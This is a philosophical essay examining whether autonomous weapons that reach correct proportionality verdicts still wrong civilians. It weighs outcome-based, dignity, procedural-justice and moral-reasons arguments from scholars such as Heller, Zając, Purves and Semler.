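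Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons are permissible only if they leave the enemy's civilians at less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and that risk is as low as is technically feasible. If both conditions hold, every civilian, including those the machine later kills, had a reason beforehand to prefer it. They compare the weapons to a dam built above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are safer with it as long as a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

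A better average does not guarantee this. Suppose the officers make 25 errors in the city centre and 5 in the outskirts, while the machine makes none in the centre and 10 in the outskirts, where it misreads an unfamiliar kind of housing.

| Who reviews the strikes | Deaths in the centre | Deaths in the outskirts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers everywhere | 125 | 25 | 150 |
| Machine everywhere | 0 | 50 | 50 |
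| Machine in the centre, officers in the outskirts | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The machine saves 100 lives overall but doubles the deaths in the outskirts. Someone who judges by outcomes can reply that the army should use the machine in the centre and the officers in the outskirts. Then 25 people die, and neither district is worse off than before. But if the army must choose one method for the whole city, counting lives favours the machine, while Simpson and Müller's test rules it out. People who judge by outcomes then have to decide whether they care about total deaths or each person's risk.

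If the machine and the officers reach the same verdicts, using the machine puts nobody at greater risk, so none of this affects the case in the title.

### Cheaper and more frequent strikes

A method that makes each strike less harmful may lead an army to carry out more strikes. Chapa recounts that in 1998 President Clinton removed a tannery owned by bin Laden from a list of missile targets. According to the 9/11 Commission, Clinton saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden significant harm. A weapon that could destroy the tannery with almost no risk to bystanders would have made the strike easier to approve.

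Suppose the 800 proportionate strikes among the thousand kill an average of 1.9 civilians each, like the one on the command post. That is 1,520 deaths, whether a human or the machine reviews the proposals. Adding the deaths from wrongly approved strikes gives 1,670 under human review and 1,570 with the machine. The machine's saving of 100 lives would disappear if it led the army to propose 6.4% more strikes of the same mix. If only the deaths from wrongly approved strikes were counted, the number of proposals would have to triple to cancel the saving.

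So it matters a great deal whether the deaths in proportionate strikes count. An outcome-based defender can say that the extra strikes bring extra military advantage, and that their harm is by definition not excessive. The defender promised better protection for a given military gain, and the machine still provides it. This reply works if the army ought to win the war. If it is fighting a war of aggression, its gains have no moral value and the 6.4% figure is the relevant one. The proportionality rule applies equally to both sides and sets no limit on how many lawful attacks they may carry out, so an army could follow it perfectly and still kill more civilians than before.

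Heller considers a similar effect on the decision to go to war and calls it the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. Democratic publics dislike losing their own soldiers. Experiments in two Western countries also found that support for military action fell as more foreign civilians were killed, even when those civilians belonged to a different religion. Weapons that spare both soldiers and civilians would therefore make wars easier to start.

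Heller replies that a ban would also endanger the soldiers of a state defending itself, such as Ukraine, and that the same objection applies to every weapon that has made war less deadly for soldiers or civilians. That seems right, and it means the objection is not really about human judgement. But human review does slow an army down. If each verdict takes one team two hours, that team can approve at most 12 strikes a day. A machine removes this limit. Someone who cares about outcomes could replace the limit with a cap on the number of strikes, but they would have to persuade an army that had just bought a faster system to accept the cap.

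### Human judgement as a means

Human judgement can have a large role in the outcome-based view, as a means of protecting civilians. Suppose the army approves a strike only when an officer and the machine both approve it. If their errors are unrelated, they will both wrongly approve, on average, 1.5 of the 200 disproportionate strikes (0.75%). About 8 people would die, compared with 50 if the machine decided alone. In a real army, requiring a second approval would also block some proportionate strikes, so the army would have to weigh the lives saved against the lost military advantage.

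This benefit depends on the officer making up their own mind. If the officer just agrees with the machine, the same 10 errors occur and 50 people die, so on the outcome-based view the officer's approval adds nothing. Heller cites research in which people trusted automated systems too much even when they were experts, worked in a team or had been warned to check the system. An army could keep the officer's judgement independent by asking for it before showing the machine's verdict, but it may not have time to do this.

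A defender of human judgement may find this too little, because the officer's role would end once a second machine could do the checking better. The outcome-based view, as defined so far, accepts that consequence because it can value human judgement only as a means to good outcomes.

A broader version of this view could count being judged by a person as a good outcome in itself, alongside staying alive. Its supporters would then rank the commander's strike on the command post above the machine's, since everything else is equal, and would weigh being judged by a person against saving lives when the two conflict. But they could no longer use this version to show that human judgement does not matter. They would have to explain why being judged by a person is good, whom it benefits, and whether people in the town would accept any extra risk to have it.

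## Whether the people at risk are owed a human decision

Supporters of the dignity objection say that an army owes a human decision to the people whose lives it endangers, and that a machine's verdict wrongs those people even when a commander would have reached the same verdict.

This objection applies even if the machine improves. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines come to target better than people and could save many lives. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *A Hazard to Human Rights*, extends the claim to a hypothetical weapon that never errs, arguing that respect for dignity depends on how an attacker decides to kill as well as on the consequences.

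### What "dignity" means

Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes a paradox in how people use the word "dignity": we say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that everyone has a dignity nobody can take away. The objection to machines relies on the second kind.

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, examined two accounts of this inherent dignity in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. According to Immanuel Kant, people have a worth beyond any price because they can govern their actions by moral principles. Killing someone destroys that capacity whatever the weapon. According to Jeremy Waldron, dignity is a kind of rank, and modern societies give everyone the respect they once reserved for nobles. Being killed by something of lower rank might then be an insult. Pop replies that death from a virus would be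 an insult too, and that campaigners rarely appeal to rank. The comparison seems unfair, since nobody gives a virus the task of deciding who dies. But Pop is right that Kant's account alone does not distinguish being killed by a machine from being shot by a person with a rifle.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complains that people use "dignity" to mean the whole of morality, or just to express disgust. As Sharkey reports, Birnbacher would limit the term to a short list of rights: not to suffer severe humiliation, to have some freedom of action, to get help in severe need, to have a minimum quality of life, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) concludes from this that it is nonsense to say, "None of my rights were violated but my human dignity was."

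Rosert and Sauer (2019) reply in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the law of war already depends on vague concepts, including proportionality. That is a fair point, but clear cases such as the village with one sniper show what the proportionality rule is about. Supporters of the dignity objection likewise need to explain what a machine's verdict does to the people near the command post that a commander's identical verdict does not.

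Most of them are thinking of the soldier whom the weapon targets. In a 2014 passage that Zając quotes, Heyns wrote that when someone uses force, the right to dignity mainly protects the people targeted, not incidental casualties. But a proportionality verdict is about the incidental casualties, such as the people in the streets around the command post.

Birnbacher takes the opposite view from Heyns and thinks civilians are the most likely victims, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Zając thinks this conclusion is too hasty, since an army can wrong even a soldier it may lawfully kill, for example by using treachery. An argument about dignity could therefore succeed for soldiers and fail for bystanders, or the reverse.

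### People as objects or data

The most common argument has two premises.

- It wrongs people to settle whether they live or die in a way that treats them as mere objects.
- A machine can only handle people as objects, because it has data about them and no idea of what a human life is.
- Therefore, letting a machine settle whether people live or die wrongs them, even if the result is right.

Rosert and Sauer write that the victim, "be she combatant or civilian", becomes a data point. Ozlem Ulgen, cited by Sharkey, argues in Kant's terms that autonomous weapons treat humans as disposable objects instead of as ends in themselves. Heyns, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that treating people as objects means giving them only instrumental value, as in slavery, or no value, as in many massacres.

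Zając replies that armies attack enemy soldiers as threats, not as objects, and that a machine which obeys the law will stop attacking a soldier who surrenders. This reply does not cover bystanders, because they threaten nobody.

Heyns's explanation does not fit bystanders well either. The army is not using the people near the command post, since the strike would work just as well if the streets were empty. The machine also gives their lives some weight, because it counts expected harm to them against the strike, and enough expected harm prevents the strike. On Birnbacher's list, using someone merely as a means includes putting them at risk of severe harm without their consent. That covers the bystanders, but it covers them equally when a commander orders the strike.

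The commander also works from data, and the estimate for the command post names nobody. Similarly, Heller points out that the crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet cannot see whom they kill, and says that most drone killings are of unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern. If working from data were enough to wrong people, most modern warfare would wrong them in the same way. The commander, unlike the machine, may know that the numbers stand for people, but then the objection is that the machine lacks understanding, rather than that it works from data.

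### Respect between attacker and victim

Robert Sparrow's 2016 article "Robots and Respect" draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even people trying to kill each other should relate to each other as persons.

- An attack is permissible only if the attacker stands in a relation of respect to the people attacked, which includes acknowledging the features that make them legitimate targets.
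- A machine cannot stand in such a relation to anyone.
- Therefore, attacks by machines are impermissible, however accurate they are.

The conclusion follows only if nobody else has this relation with the people targeted. Sparrow, in a passage quoted by Heller, allows that a robot might be a tool, in which case the relation would hold between the officer who releases it and the people the officer intends to kill. The officer need not know who they are. Zając doubts that such a relation exists in most modern combat, and asks why victims of aggression should need one with the aggressors before they may defend themselves.

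Neither of these replies covers bystanders. The officer does not intend to kill them, and they are not aggressors. They also have no feature that makes them legitimate targets, so the attacker has no such feature to acknowledge. Respecting them would have to mean something else, presumably taking seriously their claim not to be harmed and having a justification for overriding it that one could offer them.

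A commander who has weighed the strike on the command post can meet this requirement. So can one who decided in the morning that the post was worth up to two expected deaths and left a machine to check whether the strike stayed within that limit. If the machine also judged what the post was worth, the officers could give the people in the town only their reasons for relying on the machine. Those reasons may be good, but they wouldn't explain why this command post was worth these risks.

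### Considering each life afresh

A third argument asks for a particular kind of attention.

- Before anyone kills people or knowingly puts them at risk, someone who understands what the loss of a life means must consider the case.
- A machine does not understand what the loss of a life means.
- When a machine reaches the verdict, nobody else considers the case.
- Therefore, the machine's verdict wrongs the people at risk, even if it is correct.

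Human Rights Watch supports the first two premises with a remark by Peter Asaro, who thinks people can grasp the value of life because they have experienced loss and are mortal. It also quotes Heyns's 2013 report to the United Nations, which asks that a human being take responsibility for "each life lost in hostilities". Those lives include bystanders', so the argument already covers them.

According to Human Rights Watch, a killing undermines human dignity if the killer does not take into account the worth of the individual victim. A commander cannot do that for bystanders, because nobody knows before the strike whether three people will be walking past the command post, let alone which three. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out almost every attack that risks incidental harm, so it gives no reason to prefer the commander to the machine. A weaker version would require the commander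 to consider the people at risk as people, though not as individuals.

Commanders may not even contemplate the value of human life. Heller quotes Daniel Lim, who thinks the battlefield is arguably the worst possible place to expect such reflection, because soldiers hardly have the time or the emotional space for it each time they fire. Heller adds that most of them simply want to survive. This argument is strong for soldiers in a firefight but weaker for an officer who has two hours to decide and is in no danger. Safety does not guarantee reflection either, and Heller also quotes a drone pilot who said that remote combat was like a video game.

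A supporter of the objection can answer that people often fail to do what they owe others. Judges have fallen asleep during trials, but defendants are still entitled to a judge who is awake. On this view, a careless commander wrongs the people in the town just as the machine does. Lim's point then doesn't refute the duty, but it weakens the case for keeping human verdicts, because those verdicts will often lack the consideration that was the reason for keeping them.

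Zając doubts that the duty exists. Zając argues that people have a right to be treated in certain ways, but not to have others think or feel certain things about them, and that nobody could check an officer's state of mind anyway. This seems right about feelings, since an officer who weighs the strike carefully but coldly has given the people in the town what they could reasonably ask for.

Consideration also involves actions, such as spending time on the case, finding out whether the clinic next door is full, and changing the plan if it is. Other people can at least partly check these actions. A machine can do most of them too, so the disagreement is about whether they count for less when done by something that does not understand why they matter. Human Rights Watch thinks they count for less, while Zając thinks that behaviour indistinguishable from understanding is enough for practical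 purposes.

Zając suspects that Heyns and Sparrow really want mercy, meaning a decision to spare an enemy combatant whom one may lawfully kill. Zając regards the argument from mercy as the only valid dignity argument that does not reduce to another kind of argument, but considers it too weak to justify a global ban. Mercy in this sense does not apply to bystanders, because they are not liable to attack. A commander who calls off a lawful strike to protect them is therefore not showing this kind of mercy, though the decision does depend on having the freedom to hold back.

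### Torpedoes, barrages and the person who deploys the machine

In 2018 the ICRC argued that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which vehicle the weapon will strike, where or when, and so may not be applying their intent to each attack. Heller replies that this is not new. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and fired a torpedo at any submarine it identified as Soviet by sound. Artillery crews fill an area with shells, and soldiers shoot at a suspected enemy position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

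Heller says that states have long used such weapons and tactics without significant ethical objection. A person chose to use them in each case, and Heller sees no reason to think the person who activates an autonomous weapon understands the gravity of the decision any less.

These examples are good evidence that an attacker need not pick each target, but much weaker evidence about what bystanders are owed. The torpedo and the mine are for use at sea, usually with few civilians nearby. An officer who orders a barrage on a town does not know which soldiers the shells will hit, but must still weigh the expected harm to the townspeople. A machine that reaches proportionality verdicts takes over that weighing, which artillery leaves to the officer.

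Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Both belong to ICRAC, which wants limits on military robots. They object that the machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement, and they say critics can hold this view without believing that a machine decides as a person does. They also think the torpedo and the mine are poor precedents, because newer weapons use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and act with more autonomy. A soldier who fires into the trees may not know who is there, but understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it.

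Heller could reply that the commander who activates an autonomous weapon understands this too. Schwarz and Renic doubt that enough human agency is present in both cases, but they do not say how much would be enough. A more definite test for bystanders is whether anyone who understood what was at stake weighed the danger to them. The barrage meets this test if the officer obeyed the law. But when a machine judges both the value of the target and whether it justifies the deaths, nobody has weighed that danger, even if everyone who designed and activated the machine understood what killing is.

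Schwarz and Renic also reject comparing humans and machines by a single standard of effectiveness. They say the law of war was made for flawed human beings, and that Heller's long list of cognitive biases treats soldiers like faulty machines. This criticism of Heller's method has some merit. But the people in the town face the same bombs whether a person or a machine reaches the verdict. They can sensibly compare the risks, and it is hard to see why others shouldn't.

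The rest of their reply is about whether the machines will be accurate. For example, they trace Heller's figure of nearly 95% for recognising weapons to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Such doubts are a reason to test the machines properly, but they don't apply to a machine that is accurate.

### A correct verdict reached by coin toss

The idea that a procedure can wrong someone even when it reaches the right result seems more natural in a courtroom than on a battlefield. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

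- In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If the person who cuts a cake must take the last slice, they will cut equal slices to avoid getting a small one.
- In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal court should convict only people who committed the crime, and even a careful trial sometimes gets this wrong.
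- In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the way the money ends up is fair, whoever has won it.

Rawls adds that in the pure case people must actually carry out the procedure. A casino cannot take someone's money on the ground that they might have lost it in a fair game.

Clear proportionality cases resemble criminal trials. Whether the harm is excessive doesn't depend on who judges it, and a good procedure reliably finds the right answer. Close cases might be different if, as Asaro may believe, they have no right answer until someone judges them. They would then be nearer to pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it. A machine's output could match what a commander might have decided and still lack the authority of a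 decision, because no one had made a decision.

That would be a powerful argument for human judgement, but it assumes that a fair procedure for close cases must include it. Pure procedural justice does not require this in general. For example, a lottery can allocate a scarce good fairly without anyone making a judgement.

Even where there is an independent standard, a correct result may not be enough. Suppose a judge decides a burglary case by tossing a coin. The coin comes up "guilty", and the defendant did commit the burglary. Most people would probably still think the court had wronged the defendant. The example seems to support the dignity objection, but a coin toss lacks several things a trial has.

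| How the court decides | Does the verdict depend on the evidence? | Can the defendant answer the case? | Does a person judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | No | No | No |
| Judge reads the file in private | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accurate machine hears both sides | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unlike an accurate machine, the coin would convict half of all innocent defendants. Zając argues that a process which reliably does what the law requires must be sensitive to what is legally relevant, so calling it arbitrary is a contradiction. That seems right if "arbitrary" means unconnected to the evidence.

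The defendant has a serious complaint against the judge who reads the file in private, because that judge, though human, never let them answer the case. A defendant whom the machine convicted after both sides were heard has been denied neither evidence nor a reply. Any remaining complaint must be that no person judged them, which is the complaint the dignity objection depends on. Many people would probably feel that some complaint remains, but it looks much weaker than the complaint about the coin. The coin toss example therefore gets most of its force from defects that an accurate machine need not have.

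Human commanders don't give civilians near a target a hearing either. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, makes this point in reply to Asaro, who argues that people deserve a valid reason before someone kills them. The law of war does not oblige soldiers to give their victims a reason, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack are unlikely to know the reasoning behind it. In extreme cases, an army retreating from an invader may destroy things that its own civilians need to survive, and Saxon finds no suggestion that it must explain the decision to them.

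The commander who weighs the strike on the command post is therefore most like the judge who reads the file in private. The machine's strike differs from the commander's only in the last column of the table. The comparison with a trial is also imperfect. A court decides what the defendant did, but the proportionality verdict is not a finding about the bystanders' conduct, so they have no accusation to answer.

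A supporter of human judgement could argue that because the people in the town get no hearing and cannot speak for themselves, someone should speak for them, as a guardian does for a young child in court. This may be the best procedural argument for bystanders, but it does not really support leaving the verdict to the commander, who is on the other side and wants to win the battle. An officer whose only job was to argue for the civilians would represent them better, and could do so whether a commander or a machine reached the verdict.

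### When dignity favours the machine

People at risk could also claim that an army owes them the more accurate verdict. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians, while advanced autonomous weapons would reliably spare them. One objection is that sending machines to kill enemy soldiers treats those soldiers with contempt, like rats in a derelict building. Even if it does, Kahn thinks the officer should send the machines, because failing to protect the civilians would violate dignity much more seriously. Kahn reaches the same conclusion in a case where the soldiers are reliable but the machines are more reliable.

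This brings dignity close to the outcome-based view, and someone who thinks dignity depends on the process will not accept it. But that person has to explain why respecting people's worth should depend more on how the decision is made than on keeping them alive. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed strikes, human review led to 100 more deaths than the machine did, and it would be hard to justify keeping human review to those 100 people as a way of respecting them.

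Kahn's argument gives no reason to use a machine that is only as accurate as the commander, so the worry about contempt still applies. Whether using the machine shows contempt seems to depend on why the army uses it. An army that chooses a machine because it makes fewer mistakes shows concern for the people at risk. If the machine is no more accurate, the army must have some other reason, such as speed or saving its officers' time. If that army also has an officer check every fuel invoice by hand, the people in the town could fairly complain that it gives closer attention to its fuel bill than to their lives.

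The people at risk may never know if they were denied a human decision. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker points out that many weapons will be able to operate either autonomously or under remote control, and observers will be unable to tell which mode was in use when someone was killed. Baker finds a difference that no one can observe an uncomfortable basis for regulating war, but he accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom is never caught.

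Birnbacher's concern is that autonomous weapons may cause civilians such intense dread that it violates their dignity. Secrecy matters more here, because people can dread machine verdicts only if they know or suspect that the army uses them. Sharkey notes that remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause similar fear.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons compromise human dignity but that other weapons do too, and that people agree too little about what dignity is for campaigners to rely on it alone. Sharkey finds the argument that machines cannot make the judgements the law requires more convincing. Rosert and Sauer would put dignity first, because technical progress might one day refute arguments about what machines cannot do. Both positions make sense as advice to campaigners, but anyone who grants that the machine is accurate can no longer use Sharkey's preferred argument.

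### Whether people could give up the claim

If the army owes the people in the town a human decision, they should normally be able to waive it. A patient who is entitled to see a consultant can agree to see a nurse instead because the wait is shorter. In the case where waiting for the commander raises the expected deaths from 1.9 to 2.5, many people in the town would probably prefer the machine's verdict. Duncan MacIntosh, whom Heller quotes, guesses that most people would choose a good robot over a bad human who might kill someone undeserving. His guess is about a somewhat different choice, and surveys and experiments are better evidence of what people want. When the risks are equal, the people in the town have no safety reason to waive the human decision.

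Supporters of the objection may reply that nobody can give up their dignity, which the German constitution calls inviolable. But if people cannot release the army from the duty even to save their own lives, the duty begins to seem not to be for their benefit.

Some writers think the dignity of people other than the victims is at stake. Saxon rejects the claim that a machine violates the dignity of the people it kills, and argues that handing over complex moral decisions violates the dignity of the living, who lose the chance to reason and develop their judgement. Rosert and Sauer think handing over the decision to kill matters to the victim, but even more to the society that does the killing, which may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if none of its members has to bear the burden. These are reasons for an army to keep its officers thinking about whom it kills, but they do not show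 that it owes a human decision to the people near the command post.

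## Judgement, reasons and the freedom to hold back

A machine's correct verdict might also be defective because of what the machine lacks, regardless of what an army owes the people near its targets. A commander can order the strike on the command post because they understand why it is justified, and can refuse to order it even though the law allows it. A machine that reaches the same verdict may lack both that understanding and the ability to refuse.

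The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted objections that better engineering could not remove, and in 2015 they made two arguments about such deficiencies. The first is that moral judgement does not consist of rules, so nobody can program it. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it always does the right thing.

### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

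Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper, gives the argument about rules in this form.

- A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write moral judgement down as a complete set of principles.
- Nobody can write it down in that way.
- Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The claim that nobody can write this judgement down comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell, whom the post quotes, held that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, following it mechanically would sometimes give an answer that seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and says general principles play no part in moral judgement. Suppose an army tells its officers never to accept more than two expected civilian deaths for an attack on a command post. The rule works in ordinary cases, but the limit seems too low when the enemy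 staff inside are directing a massacre and too high when they are about to surrender. The army can add exceptions for these cases, but McDowell would expect those to need further exceptions.

Purves and colleagues say much less about the claim that a machine would need such a code. They rely partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer has to follow explicit instructions and that no list of instructions could capture the tacit knowledge people use when they decide. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a machine can learn from a large set of sample cases. Its programmers give it a method for generalising from them and do not have to state any moral principles. Most current AI works roughly like this, so the objection needs restating to apply to it.

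One could restate the argument by saying that a trained system is still a program, with very long rules made of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. This is true, but it changes the meaning of "rules". McDowell was writing about codes that a thoughtful person could draw up, and his argument does not show that no procedure of any length could track good moral judgement. A machine can do without rules in the sense of principles that a person could state, and nobody has shown that moral judgement is beyond rules in the sense of anything a computer can carry out. The argument needs a single meaning of "rules" that makes both premises true, and it is hard to find one.

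Purves and colleagues say that their argument, if correct, also applies to every future AI. That is a large claim to rest on a disputed theory of morality, and Philosophical Disquisitions points out that predictions about what AI can never do have often been wrong.

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks raises an objection that does apply to learning systems. A system trained to predict people's moral verdicts is not making moral judgements, Sparks argues, because it cannot stand back from its own aims and ask whether it would be right to pursue them. A machine trained on officers' verdicts might correctly predict that officers would approve the strike on the command post, but a commander who knows that every colleague would approve can still wonder whether they are all wrong. Sparks also worries that such machines would preserve the opinions of imperfect people at one moment in history.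 But Sparks sees no reason why machines that make real moral judgements could not be built, so the objection is to one way of building machines.

None of this matters much to the command-post case if the only worry is that a machine without moral judgement will make mistakes, because in that case we assume the verdict is correct. If a machine can reach the correct verdict without moral judgement, critics have to explain what is wrong with its doing so.

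### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues accept that machines might notice more of the relevant facts than soldiers do and carry out decisions more reliably. But they think even a machine that always did what morality requires would lack something, because it would not act for moral reasons.

They support this with two invented soldiers. One is a sociopath, who does not count harm to others as any reason against an act. He joins the army while his country is fighting a just war, and he kills only enemy soldiers he is allowed to kill. The other is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. He enlists when an army made up mostly of that group invades his country, and he too kills only legitimate targets. Purves and colleagues expect most people to be uneasy about sending either man to fight when a soldier with better motives is available. They think sending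 a machine is troubling in the same way.

The underlying idea is moral worth, the credit someone deserves for doing the right thing for the right reasons. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives every customer the correct change because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing but deserves no moral credit. Purves and colleagues borrow an account from the philosopher Julia Markovits, on which an action has moral worth if the person does it for the same reasons that make it right. If the strike on the command post is right, it is right because of what it does to the enemy and how few civilians it endangers. An officer who orders it to win a promotion does the right thing, but the action has no moral worth.

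One could reply that the shopkeeper's customers have no complaint, since they got their change. On the usual view, the lack of moral worth affects only what we should think of the shopkeeper. Purves and colleagues therefore defend a stronger claim, that acting rightly in war requires the right intention. Augustine and Aquinas required this for going to war, and Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to the individual soldier. If they are right, the racist soldier acts wrongly each time he kills, even though a soldier with the right intention would have been justified in killing the same people.

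Both examples are about killing enemy soldiers. A version for proportionality verdicts would be an officer who hates the people of the town and is glad of the one-in-ten chance that ten of them will die, but who approves the strike only after checking that the expected harm is not excessive. Much of the unease about him is distrust, since he will probably one day approve a strike he should refuse. To test the argument, we have to suppose that he never will. The townspeople might still resent being at the mercy of someone who hopes they die. But a machine does not hope for anything, so their resentment of the officer is not a reason to object to the machine.

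The closer comparison is with an officer who feels nothing about the deaths and treats them as a number to keep below a limit. Purves and colleagues recall Bernard Williams's criticism of utilitarianism. In his example, a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Williams thought utilitarians were probably right that Jim should shoot, but objected that they treat the answer as obvious. Similarly, a good commander who approves the strike still regards the possible deaths as a terrible loss. An indifferent officer who approves it gets the right answer but misses part of what makes the question hard.

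This is a real difference between the two officers, and it might be a reason to promote the other one, but it doesn't show that the indifferent officer has wronged the people in the town. The alternative to the machine also matters. Purves and colleagues compare it with a soldier who acts for good reasons, but armies also contain people who don't. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to regular troops, who will probably act for the right reason but might not. On that argument, only ideal soldiers would be better than the machine, and even they might not be if the machine saved lives.

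That conclusion depends on how bad wrong reasons are compared with having no reasons. Suppose 100 officers all reach correct verdicts, 95 out of concern for civilians and military need and 5 out of hatred. Replacing them with a machine would remove the 5 decisions made from hatred, but also the 95 made for good reasons. Someone who prefers the machine on these grounds alone has to think that deciding from hatred is more than 19 times as bad as deciding for good reasons is good. Some people may think so, but it isn't obvious.

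Purves and colleagues call their objection a strong pro tanto reason against using the machine, but they do not claim that it is decisive. They compare an ordinary landmine, which explodes under anyone who steps on it, with an improved one that could tell soldiers from civilians. The objection applies only to the improved mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues nevertheless accept that its ability to tell soldiers from civilians would make it morally better than the ordinary mine.

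It is strange that a serious objection should apply to the better mine and not to the worse one. A supporter could rightly say that the ordinary mine has a much bigger fault of its own. Still, the example suggests that the objection is not very strong, since few people would hesitate over which mine to prefer. Purves and Jenkins themselves later wrote with Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have had difficulty explaining why being killed by an autonomous weapon instead of a person should make a significant moral difference.

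In the command-post case, however, even a weak reason would favour the commander, so the argument can succeed there without being strong. It still depends on the premise that machines cannot act for reasons.

### Reasons without consciousness

Purves and colleagues support that premise with philosophical accounts of acting for a reason. On some accounts it takes beliefs and desires, and on others it takes an attitude of treating some fact as a reason. They think an AI has none of these. They also suggest that moral judgement may require conscious experience, which they say most philosophers of mind do not expect machines to have.

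Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity with no conscious experience could still act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler uses "consciousness" to mean what an experience feels like from the inside, such as the way pain hurts. Semler considers each ability that moral agency seems to need and asks whether it depends on feeling anything.

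Semler begins with action. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take a passport there, without the belief feeling like anything. Someone can want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. If beliefs, desires and intentions need no feeling, an entity without feelings could have all three and act on them.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and pain is a hard case because it seems one has to feel pain to know what it is. Semler replies that someone who had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. That would be enough to know one's obligations.

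The agent must then respond to moral reasons, which means noticing the morally relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and deciding differently when they change. According to Semler, a non-conscious agent acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right. Semler also replies to Purves and colleagues that if the trouble is that nobody can write morality down as rules, the problem is with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

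This suggests a way to tell machines apart in the command post case. One machine calls off the strike when the clinic next door fills up because it aims to spare the patients. Another has learned only that officers tend to refuse strikes near buildings with a red cross on the roof. The two give the same verdict until the army encounters a clinic with no red cross. A machine that is accurate across a wide enough range of cases must respond to the facts that matter, because otherwise it would get some unusual case wrong. Accuracy is therefore evidence that a machine responds to those facts, although it could do so without having any aims of its own, as a thermostat responds to cold.

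Nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the possibility of such understanding is partly speculative. Semler says the argument mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. People who base moral responsibility on emotions will not accept the argument. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Semler discusses, thinks a competent moral agent must have felt some pleasure and pain, though not every kind. Semler answers that ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they can't imagine how the octopus feels. Véliz could reply that all of these people have felt something. The examples show that people can understand things far beyond their own experience, but not that an agent that has never felt anything could understand them.

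If Semler is right, the objection from reasons applies only to some accurate machines, and engineers might eventually build machines that avoid it. Purves and colleagues hoped to rule out that possibility. Semler leaves room for a different claim, that some decisions ought to be made by a conscious agent even if a non-conscious one could act for the same reasons. But anyone who makes that claim about proportionality verdicts has to explain why a conscious agent should make them.

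### Taking a correct verdict on trust

An army could try to avoid the problem by having the machine advise and a commander decide. Suppose the commander accepts the machine's verdict on the command post because the machine has an excellent record. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion because a trusted source has reached it. The commander may then know that the strike is not excessive without understanding why, as most people know their blood type.

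On Alison Hills's account, which Semler quotes, someone who understands why a moral claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons, and the reasons from the conclusion, in this case and in similar ones. A commander who defers to the machine lacks this understanding. The commander can probably follow an explanation, but if the chance of ten deaths rose from one in ten to one in five, he or she would have no idea whether the strike was still acceptable and would have to ask the machine again.

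Paulina Sliwa, another philosopher Semler discusses, objects that this account confuses understanding with being able to put it into words. An experienced officer may see at once that a strike would be excessive but be unable to say exactly why. That seems right, and it narrows the complaint about deference to commanders who could not have told right from wrong in the case without the machine, however well they can talk about it.

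It is less clear why anyone but the commander should care. The people in the town face the same risks whether the officer understands the verdict or takes it on trust. An officer who understands a verdict can usually protect them by catching mistakes, but here the verdict is assumed to be accurate. The commander's decision to defer may have less moral worth, though perhaps not none, because a strong desire to avoid killing people without good reason is an admirable motive for consulting the most reliable source available.

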